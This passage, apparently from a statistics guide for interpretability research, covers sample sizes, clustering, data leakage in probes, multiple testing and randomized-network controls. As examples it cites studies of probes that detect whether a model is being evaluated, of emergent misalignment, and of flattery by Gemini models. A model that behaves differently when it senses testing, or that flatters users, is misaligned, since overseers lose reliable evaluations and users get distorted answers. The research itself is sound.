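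Randomising the labels keeps such a preference from biasing the average, but the preference still adds noise. Suppose a vector's effect is 0.5 when the intended answer is A and −0.1 when it is B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each type of prompt. The average effect is 0.2 and the overall standard deviation is 0.42, so d_z is 0.47 and the study needs 38 prompts. If the researcher uses equal numbers of each type and measures the noise within each type, the standard deviation is 0.3 and about 20 prompts are enough. Running every question with both labellings and averaging the two effects also removes this source of noise.

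Covariate adjustment can further reduce the number of pairs needed by using a variable that predicts the differences within pairs. If the variable has a correlation of r with the differences, adjusting for it multiplies their variance by 1 − r². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the same factor for studies that combine a few hard-to-obtain measurements with easily obtained predictions for many other examples. With a correlation of 0.6, the number of pairs needed to detect a d_z of 0.1 falls from 785 to about 502.

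Adjusting for a variable after pairing helps only if the variable predicts the difference within a pair. A variable can predict the measurements very well without predicting that difference. In the example where topic explained 99% of the variance in projections, pairing had already removed that variance, so adjusting for topic afterwards would gain nothing. The variable must also be one that the intervention cannot affect. For example, the researcher can adjust for the length of the question but not for the length of the steered reply, which steering may have changed.

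### When a few prompts carry the mean

A few large effects can make the mean change statistically significant even if most prompts show no change. If steering changes the logit difference by 2.5 on 4 of 50 prompts and has no effect on the other 46, the mean change is 0.20, with p = 0.044. Reporting only the mean would wrongly suggest a modest general effect.

Extreme prompts can also hide an effect. If 49 prompts shift by about 0.1 and one shifts by −5, the mean is almost zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is less sensitive to such values. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The value of −5 gets the highest rank, 50, but it would get the same rank if it were −0.5. The ranks of the 49 positive differences add up to 1,225, compared with about 638 expected if there were no effect, so the result is highly significant. In the example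 with 4 responsive prompts, the test discards the 46 zeros and finds no significant effect (p = 0.125).

If the differences follow a bell curve, the rank test needs only about 5% more pairs than the t-test. But it tests whether the differences tend to be positive, which is not always what the experimenter wants to know. If steering makes a model much more dangerous on 4 prompts out of 50, those 4 matter most, and the rank test would be a poor choice because it gives them little weight. A plot of the individual differences would show whether they follow a bell curve and whether a few are much larger than the rest.

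The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the mean without assuming a normal distribution, but the researcher has to resample whole pairs, as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* do. Resampling the two conditions separately breaks the pairing and, if their correlation is 0.9, makes the interval about three times too wide. The bootstrap also can't make up for a sample that is too small. If only 4 prompts show an effect, the interval depends almost entirely on those 4.

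### Confounds that more pairs do not remove

Matched prompts often differ in more than the intended feature. If the polite prompts are also longer, the mean difference is the effect of politeness plus the effect of length. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't separate the two effects.

Good pairing makes such a confound easier to mistake for a finding. Suppose politeness has no effect on the projection, but the extra length of the polite prompts raises it by 0.05. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the researcher would need about 6,280 prompts per set without pairing, but only 65 pairs if the correlation within pairs is 0.99.

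In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied whether models can tell when someone is testing them. She trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. She used 1,076 prompts of each kind and matched the two sets by length, but the benchmark questions also had a rigid format, such as multiple choice. When she had another model rewrite user requests in that format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

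Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, so that format no longer predicted the answer. The error on reformatted requests fell to 7.2%. This is good evidence that the original probe relied on format, but weaker evidence that the new probe detects testing itself, because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections, which may differ in ways other than format.

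In the politeness example, the researcher could write a third version of each question that is as long as the polite one but no more polite than the plain one, and compare the polite version with it. Adjusting for length afterwards is less reliable because, if every polite question is longer than its partner, the adjusted estimate depends on an assumption about how length affects the projection.

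### What a template can support

Prompt pairs from a template are easy to match closely, and the differences within each pair vary little from one pair to the next. But they vary little partly because all the pairs use the same words, and another wording may give a different result.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task as a user's request and as a test, and the researchers matched the two versions in style, length and topic. Sixteen pairs can be enough if the differences between the versions are consistent. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied how much such directions depend on wording. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second to make 36 contrasts, keeping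 the task text identical.

With the wording fixed, the direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the full set of tasks, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who used one wording could therefore have found a very stable direction from a few tasks without learning that another wording would give a quite different one. On another researcher's published prompts, which had more varied text, a single item gave a similarity of only 0.14.

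The wording also changed the conclusions. Noël scored how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four models of different sizes. Changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was similar on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so sampling error in those prompts does not explain the reversal.

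Noël also estimated how reliably the scores would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability would reach only 0.021 with one wording and unlimited tasks, but 0.541 with unlimited wordings and the original number of tasks. These figures depend on the wordings he chose, which were not a random sample of what researchers write. But the gap is so large that someone writing 200 pairs would probably do better to spread them over many wordings than to use one template.

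## What counts as one independent example

The sample sizes so far, such as the 1,571 prompts per set for a d of 0.1, are numbers of independent examples. It is easy to collect more activations than that, since 50 responses of 200 tokens each contain 10,000. But the activations in one response share a topic, a style and much of their preceding text, so each is partly predictable from the others. The 10,000 activations may provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones.

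### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose a token's projection is the sum of a part that all tokens of the same prompt share and a part specific to that token. Call the variance of the shared part b and the variance of the specific part w. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the shared part's portion of the total:

ICC = b / (b + w)

It is 0 if tokens from the same prompt are no more alike than tokens from different prompts, and 1 if all tokens of a prompt have the same projection. With k prompts of m tokens each, the shared parts average out over only k prompts, while the specific parts average out over all km tokens:

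variance of the mean = b/k + w/(km)

If every token were independent, the variance would be (b + w)/(km). Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect. With 50 prompts, 200 tokens per prompt and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to 99.5 independent ones. The true standard error is about ten times the one calculated by treating all 10,000 tokens as independent. If half the prompts were polite, half were blunt and politeness had no effect, a t-test on the tokens would still be significant in more than 80% of studies.

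Longer responses hardly help. As m grows, w/(km) shrinks towards zero but b/k stays the same, so the effective sample size can't exceed k/ICC.

| Tokens per prompt (50 prompts) | Total tokens | Effective size, ICC 0.5 | Effective size, ICC 0.1 | Effective size, ICC 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 91 | 263 | 459 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 100 | 478 | 3,344 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 498 | 4,764 |
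| No limit | | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

The effective sample size can be larger than the number of prompts because it is used with a d measured in standard deviations of single-token values. A researcher who averages the 200 tokens in each prompt has only 50 examples, but the averages vary less than single-token values, so a d of 0.10 becomes about 0.14 and the power is the same.

Researchers first used the design effect in survey sampling, and later in trials that assign whole classrooms or clinics to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20. An ICC of 0.01 increases the variance by 19% in classes of 20 pupils, but with 200 tokens per prompt it about triples the variance.

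In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured the clustering in a study of flattery by Google's Gemini models. The 8,830 responces came from 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the effective sample size was about 1,716, and confidence intervals that ignored the clustering were about 2.3 times too narrow. Collecting more responses to the same prompts could not raise the effective sample size above 350/0.171, or about 2,050.

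That correction is right for an average over prompts. It may greatly overstate the uncertainty when comparing two conditions on the same prompts, because each prompt's baseline level cancels, as in any paired design. The relevant ICC is then that of the differences between conditions.

### Probes that recognise the response

Bogdan, the psychologist behind the school-lunch example, showed in 2025 how similar activations are within one response. He had R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 50 questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test and recorded the layer-10 activation at every token, which gave more than 10,000 activations. He then trained a logistic regression to identify which of the 50 responses a single activation came from. It was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Bogdan wondered whether such high accuracy was a mistake, but a random forest,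 a different kind of classifier, was also far above chance, at 65%.

He used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Splitting the tokens at random puts some from every response in both the training and the test data. This does no harm if the aim is to recognise responses, but it can invalidate a test of anything else. Suppose a probe is meant to predict from any token whether the model's final answer will be correct. All tokens of a response have the same label, so a probe that recognises the response can get the label right without detecting correctness. If it recognises 90% of tokens and guesses half of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 95%, and it could score this well even if the researcher had assigned each response's label by tossing a coin.

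The solution is to split the data by response, so that all tokens of a response go into either the training set or the test set. With coin-toss labels, accuracy then falls back to about 50%. This corrects the evaluation, but the probe can still fit the quirks of individual responses during training, and Bogdan warns that adding tokens from the same responses may even make it worse. In one project he kept only one data point per response. The error bar also has to reflect the number of responses. An accuracy based on 50 responses can have a standard error of 7 percentage points, whereas a calculation that treats 10,000 tokens as independent would give at most 0.5.

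Exact copies are an extreme case of examples that are not independent. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control in which probes separated two groups almost perfectly, even though there was no meaningful difference between them. This happened because the random split had placed identical activation vectors in both the training and test data. Keeping all copies of a vector on the same side of the split removed the problem.

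A leak can also lower accuracy. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in pairs with nearly identical text and opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, well below chance, but rose to 56% when the pairs stayed together. A researcher who chose a layer using accuracies from the random split could easily have chosen the wrong one.

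Sometimes the way the data is split barely changes a probe's score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trained probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all variants of a problem in the same fold. In all five models, the two scores agreed to within 0.003 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to recover the probabilities of a random process's hidden states. The probes explained a median of 98.6% of the variance when the researchers split token positions at random, 97.0% when they trained on one stretch of a sequence and tested on the rest, and 97.6% when they tested on new sequences. But for one process, the fit worsened steadily as a parameter increased, and this decline appeared only with the two stricter splits.

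### The unit depends on the claim

The right unit is whatever a researcher would have to collect new samples of to test the claim again. A single token is the unit only when the claim is about one text, such as that the projection is higher in the second half of a particular response. Even then, neighbouring tokens are not independent, so it is safer to compare longer blocks of text.

For a claim about how a model answers a fixed prompt, the unit is the response, because separately sampled replies are independent draws of what the model might answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely, and sampled 50 replies to each of eight standard questions. This gives 400 independent replies for a claim about those eight questions, but only eight clusters for a claim about questions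 in general, worth about 25 independent replies if the ICC is 0.3. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit.

Most claims about activations concern a kind of prompt, so each prompt counts as one independent example. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which examines how a model handles conflicts between values, takes one activation from each of 100 prompts, at the last token before the response. *READER* (2026) tests whether a classifier can identify which of 100 sources wrote a response. Its 50,000 responses come from only 500 prompts, and it keeps all responses to a prompt in the same data split.

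If a claim is meant to hold for any wording, the independent unit is the template, so 200 prompts from four templates are only four clusters. Researchers can instead limit the claim to the templates they tested. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models that grade text change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. It uses five templates for each task and treats them as a fixed set, so its error bars cover new items but not new wordings.

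Prompts can also share a topic. The 250 items in one of the *JudgeSense* tasks came from only 50 topics, though resampling whole topics instead of items changed none of the conclusions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests its probes on one type of scenario at a time, after training them on the other seven, and keeps all templates and variants of a type together. This is a good test of whether a probe works on an unfamiliar type of scenario, but a claim about all types would rest on eight examples.

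When a claim is about what a training procedure produces, each training run with a different seed counts as one independent example. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. He looked for attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) that attend mainly to the preceding token. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more across seeds. A study of one seed could not have shown that only the time was likely to recur.

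For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one example, so thousands of prompts on one model still give n = 1. More prompts only make the estimate for that model more precise. Suppose the effect of politeness has a mean of 0.1 across models and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single model would then have a 16% chance of an effect in the opposite direction, no matter how many prompts the researcher ran. One model also gives no estimate of how much models differ, so the researcher can't calculate an error bar for the general claim. If the researcher could measure the effect exactly in each model, ten independent models would give 80% power to show that the mean is not zero.

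Related models are not independent, because they share training data and methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. When they treated the models as independent, rewording reduced agreement by more than their threshold of two percentage points on all four tasks. Clustering the models by developer made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and this result then held for only two tasks. The researchers have withdrawn a broader claim that an earlier version of the study based on three models from one developer.

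Many claims about a single model are useful, particularly if the model is widely used. Nadaf's results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model, as the paper acknowledges. The error bars are appropriate for that model but don't cover others.

### More replies or more prompts

When prompts are hard to write, it is tempting to sample more replies to the existing ones. Miller's split of the variance shows how much this helps. With n prompts and K replies to each,

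variance of the mean = (variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n

In Miller's example from the first section, the variance is 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 between replies to the same prompt. Compared with one reply per prompt, two replies reduce the variance of the mean by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More replies cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between prompts remains. The ICC of the replies is 1/3, so by the same limit as for tokens, n prompts cannot give a more precise mean than 3n independent replies.

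For a fixed total number of replies, it is better to use new prompts. One reply to each of 600 prompts gives a standard error of 0.020, while six replies to each of 100 prompts give 0.033. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing a prompt costs c times as much as generating a reply, the best number of replies per prompt is

K = √(c × variance within a prompt / variance between prompts)

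With Miller's variances and a prompt that costs as much as 50 replies, K is √(50 × 2) = 10.

Miller also gives a formula for comparing two conditions, A and B, on the same prompts:

number of prompts = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the conditions, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances within a prompt. Suppose the variances are as before and the two conditions' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, which makes ω² 1/12. Detecting a difference of three percentage points then takes 3,634 prompts with one reply per condition and 1,018 with ten. With unlimited replies, or with probabilities read directly from the model, it still takes 727. (Miller gives 969 for this last case because he uses 1/9 for ω², but his own assumptions imply 1/12.)

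In a study of activations, repeated sampling helps only if the activations come from the model's own replies, because each reply is a different text.

### Analysing clustered data

The simplest remedy is to average the measurements within each unit, then apply an ordinary t-test to the averages. This works whatever the pattern of similarity within a unit, so it can handle neighbouring tokens that are usually more alike than distant ones. With few units, the significance threshold is higher (2.36 standard errors for the mean of eight units) and the averages must be roughly normal.

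A researcher can reduce each unit to a single correlation in the same way. Bogdan and his colleagues compared two measures of how the sentences in a model's reasoning influence one another, with thousands of values for each of 20 responses. They calculated the correlation within each response and averaged the 20 results. Pooling the values would have given more than 100,000 data points and a meaninglessly small p-value. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 responses, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 0.0004 if both signs are equally likely.

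Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the individual measurements but allow for similarity within clusters. In Miller's version, one subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares the sums:

standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster sums) / number of scores

If the scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was only 1.10 and the effective size was about 2,890. RACE-H was therefore the more precise test, despite having far fewer questions. *evalci* applies the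 same kind of correction when a model answers each item several times.

With few clusters, this formula gives too small a standard error. Suppose one prompt has the scores 1 and 1 and another has 0 and 0. The deviations from the overall mean sum to 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, so the formula gives a standard error of √2/4, or about 0.35. Computing it from the two prompt averages gives 0.5. A common correction, CR1, multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and also gives 0.5 here. Bellibatlu and colleagues combine CR1 with the higher thresholds of a t-test with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Bowyer and colleagues warn about normal approximations in small samples, and here the relevant sample size is the number of clusters, however many tokens each contains.

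A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the result each time. It is convenient for statistics such as the median, whose standard error has no simple formula. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses one because attention heads in the same layer share their inputs, so a test that treats every head as independent exaggerates the evidence. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. With five, there are only 126 distinct resamples, and the standard error of a mean is about 11% too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues report only results with at least 100 clusters, which excluded one result with 17 clusters and another with 80.

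Mixed models estimate the variance both between and within clusters, and can handle several levels of clustering, such as prompts within topics. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* used them to estimate ICCs in medical trials, and a pilot study of activations could do the same. If every prompt appears in both conditions, the model should let both the baseline and the effect vary between prompts. Otherwise the standard error will ignore the variation in the effect and will usually be too small. With five prompts, the true variance between prompts could plausibly be from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, so the analysis needs a small-sample correction such as Kenward–Roger, and averaging to one value per prompt is often safer.

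## How testing many layers, heads and features raises the sample size

The 1,571 prompts per set in the running example are enough for one test at a layer chosen in advance. Researchers usually don't know beforehand where in the model an effect will appear, so they test every layer, every attention head or thousands of features. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% requires a stricter significance level for each test, and therefore more prompts.

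### How false positives add up

When m null hypotheses are all true, the expected number of false positives is m × α. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic prompt editing, gives the example of 60 tests at the 0.05 level, which produce about three false positives by chance. Experiments on a language model's internals can involve far more tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and GPT-2 XL, where they split each layer they analysed into 16,384 features. If politeness had no effect, testing 32 layers at the same level would give 1.6 false positives on average, and testing 16,384 features would give 819.

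These averages don't depend on whether the tests are related, but the chance of at least one false positive does. It is 81% for 32 independent tests, and would be 5% if all the layers gave identical results. Real models lie in between, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. This similarity also means that false positives tend to occur in neighbouring layers, so ten significant layers in a row may all come from one unlucky sample of prompts.

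### Sample sizes with a corrected significance level

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less however the tests are related. The sample-size formula stays the same apart from the first z-value:

n per group = 2 × (z for α/m + z for power)² / d²

For 32 layers, α/m is 0.0016 and its z-value is 3.16, so detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 2 × (3.16 + 0.84)² / 0.01, or about 3,200 prompts per set. For 16,384 features, α/m is 0.000003 and its z-value is 4.67, which raises the sample size to about 6,100 prompts per set.

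| Number of tests | Example | Threshold in standard errors | Per group for d = 0.1 | Minimum detectable d with 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One layer chosen in advance | 1.96 | 1,570 | 0.28 |
| 32 | Layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 3.16 | 3,210 | 0.40 |
| 144 | Attention heads of GPT-2 small | 3.58 | 3,910 | 0.44 |
| 1,024 | Attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 4.06 | 4,810 | 0.49 |
| 16,384 | Features at one layer of GPT-2 XL | 4.67 | 6,070 | 0.55 |
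| 1,000,000 | | 5.45 | 7,920 | 0.63 |

The required number of prompts grows slowly with the number of tests because the tails of a bell curve fall so steeply that a slightly higher threshold excludes most chance results. Each tenfold increase in tests adds 1,000 to 1,100 prompts per set. Going from one test to a million multiplies the sample size by five, while halving the effect to 0.05 multiplies it by four even with a single test.

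With the sample fixed at 1,570 prompts per set, the correction reduces power from 80% for one test to 36% for 32 tests and 3% for 16,384. The number of tests, m, should include every layer, token position and method of averaging that the researcher tried and could have reported, including those left out of the final report.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Someone who wants a list of features for further study can usually tolerate a few wrong ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05/m. They then find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit and declare the first k results significant. With 16,384 features, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.000003,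 the same as under Bonferroni, but the limit for the hundredth is 0.0003.

How many prompts this saves depends on how many features really differ. If 1% of the 16,384 features shift by 0.1 standard deviations, about 3,800 prompts per set are enough to detect 80% of them, with about seven false positives. If 10% shift, about 2,750 prompts per set are enough. If only one feature shifts, the procedure is hardly less strict than Bonferroni. Nobody knows the share in advance, so it is safer to plan for a low one.

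Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are random copies of the features. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small model, Pythia-70M, and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Each knockoff should correlate with the other features as its original does, but it has no link of its own to whether the review is positive. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on the originals and the knockoffs, and kept a feature if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a large enough margin. The number of knockoffs whose weights exceeded their originals' by the same margin is a rough estimate of how many of the kept features passed by luck. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

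Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal about sentiment, but the test can't show this. A feature may fail the test because its effect is too small to detect with 4,096 sentences, or because it duplicates another feature. The 10% limit also depends on how closely the knockoffs match the original features. Enkhbayar generated them from bell curves, which poorly fit features that are usually zero.

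### Permutation tests for correlated layers

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, and a permutation test can account for the correlation. The researcher shuffles the labels "polite" and "blunt" among the prompts, keeping each prompt's 32 projections together, then calculates the difference between the two groups at every layer, measured in standard errors, and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold for all layers is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

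Shuffling the labels breaks any link between the projections and politeness but preserves the links between layers. The threshold therefore falls between 1.96, if the layers are identical, and about 3.16, if they are unrelated. If the 32 layers behave like five independent tests, the threshold is about 2.57, and the study needs about 2,330 prompts per set instead of 3,210. The saving is much smaller for features that are only weakly correlated. With matched pairs, instead of shuffling labels, the researcher flips the sign of all 32 differences in a pair together.

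Recording the maximum also saves computing time. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so testing 16,384 features separately with a Bonferroni correction would take about 330,000 shuffles. If the question is only whether the activations differ at all, one joint test can replace the separate ones.

### Why the best layer looks too good

All these methods correct the p-values but not the estimated effects. Suppose politeness shifts the projection by 0.1 at all 32 layers, and a researcher with 200 prompts per set reports the layer with the largest difference. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The largest of 32 independent errors averages 2.07 standard errors, or 0.207, so the reported effect averages about 0.31. With 1,570 prompts per set, the reported effect still averages 0.17. The exaggeration is smaller if the errors are correlated across layers. With 200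 prompts per set and a correlation of 0.9 between the errors at any two layers, the reported effect also averages about 0.17.

Brain researchers who search through many measurements have the same problem. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compared small samples of brain recordings with the full dataset. With samples of 30, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The study measured effects by the share of variance they explain, which grows with the square of d for small effects, so a fivefold exaggeration slightly more than doubles d.

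Choosing between prompts can exaggerate results in the same way. *ESPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, picks the best of about ten candidates on 30 examples. If all ten had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the winner would score about 83% on average. To reduce the role of luck, *ESPO* draws 20 bootstrap resamples of the 30 examples and keeps the candidate that wins most often. Resampling can reveal that a win was narrow, but because every resample comes from the same 30 examples, a candidate that happens to suit them will usually keep winning, however many resamples are drawn.

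### Selecting on one half and estimating on the other

A better remedy is to choose the layer using one half of the prompts and estimate its effect using the other half. The second half had no influence on the choice, so its estimate is unbiased and its test needs no correction. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,571 prompts per set in the second half, or 3,142 per set in total if the halves are equal. A Bonferroni correction over 32 layers requires almost the same number, 3,210 per set.

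Splitting the data is worse than testing all of it with a correction when an effect is present at only one layer. With independent errors, a researcher using the first half would pick the right layer only about two thirds of the time. The overall power would be about 53%, compared with 79% for a Bonferroni test on all 3,142 prompts per set. With 16,384 features, the researcher would pick the right one only about one time in ten. Someone who mainly wants to locate an effect should therefore use all the data with a correction, then collect new prompts to measure the effect's size.

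*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and other structures inside models. It provides a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning the methods, and two test sets, one of them private, for measuring the results. For a task about people's names, the private set uses names that do not occur in the public data.

One entry's results show why the separation matters. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compared several ways of selecting a circuit's edges, which are the connections between components, and used the validation sets to choose between them. One score measured how much of a model's performance circuits of different sizes could restore. Across six combinations of model and task, the chosen method improved this score by an average of about 7% on the validation sets and about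 2% on the public test sets. The gain was smaller on the test set in all six combinations. One would expect a smaller gain on new data after choosing the best of several methods, although the test sets may also have been harder to improve on.

### Errors that more prompts do not cure

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing its trained weights with random ones.

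The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this random network and averaged the activations over tokens. At each layer, they computed the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and correlated the activations along each one with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of these correlations were significant at various layers. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is enough to reach significance. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

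Each correlation was weak, and the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even a random network gives each word its own vector. A review that contains "awful" therefore produces different activations from one that contains "excellent", and a probe can learn the difference. Using more reviews would make this result more significant, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

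The essay distinguishes four types of failure, and collecting more prompts helps with only one of them.

| Type of failure | Example | Effect of more prompts | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A noisy average, or many tests without a correction | Less noise, but just as many false positives per test | Correct for the number of tests; repeat with other training seeds |
| Misspecification | A single direction for a property that the model represents in several | None | Allow more complex explanations |
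| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits that reproduce the behaviour equally well | None | Use other interventions |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Concluding that a network computes a property because a probe can read it | None | Add a control that matches the claim |

Using more prompts only partly solves even the problem of estimation error. If no layer has a real effect, testing 32 layers at the 0.05 level without correction gives an average of 1.6 false positives, whether the experiment uses 20 prompts or 20,000.

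The essay illustrates non-identifiability with a small network in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. With either component switched off, the other still reproduces the output for every input, so testing more inputs can't show whether the circuit is A, B or both. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 can distinguish these circuits, because the full network then outputs 1 but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0.

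### Comparing with a randomized network

To find out whether a result reflects what a network learned, the researcher can run the same analysis on networks with the same design and random weights. With B random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The researchers tried this on BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks. Probes at every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. But comparing the probes with guessing greatly exaggerated what training had added.

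In a second test, probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

The comparison also depends on what the researcher randomizes. When the researchers used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names, they kept the trained word vectors that enter the first layer and randomized only the layers above. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variance in location on their own and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers add something to the word vectors. Shuffling the place names instead would have tested only whether the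 activations contain any information about location.

These tests also need a correction for the number of layers. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042. With fewer than 239 random networks, no layer can pass, however well it performs. Recording the best layer's score for each random network avoids this, as in the permutation test above.

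### Clear effects and unstable circuits

Finding a circuit involves testing thousands of edges. For the patching experiments on GPT-2 small described in the first section, Méloux and colleagues report each edge's coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, so it is the reciprocal of d_z. It was often near 0.5 for exact scores, which gives a d_z of about 2, but often above 1 for the fast gradient-based approximation, which gives a d_z below 1.

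These effects are much larger than 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a t-test needs about 5 inputs to show that an edge's mean score differs from zero when its d_z is 2, and 10 when its d_z is 1. A Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small raises these numbers to only about 20 and 45.

The circuits were nevertheless unstable. Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs 100 times, searched for a circuit each time and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Averages for individual model-task pairs ranged from 0.33 for one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 1.00 for another in GPT-2 small.

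The circuits vary because a search has to rank the edges against one another as well as test whether each differs from zero. Suppose one edge has a mean effect of 1.00 and another 0.95, each with a standard deviation half its mean, and their effects are unrelated across inputs. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.69, so its d_z is only 0.07 and detecting it takes about 1,500 inputs. With 25 inputs, the weaker edge would rank higher 36% of the time. If the cut-off for the circuit falls between them, chance largely determines which edge is included. Quadrupling the number of inputs halves the range of effects around the cut-off where this happens.

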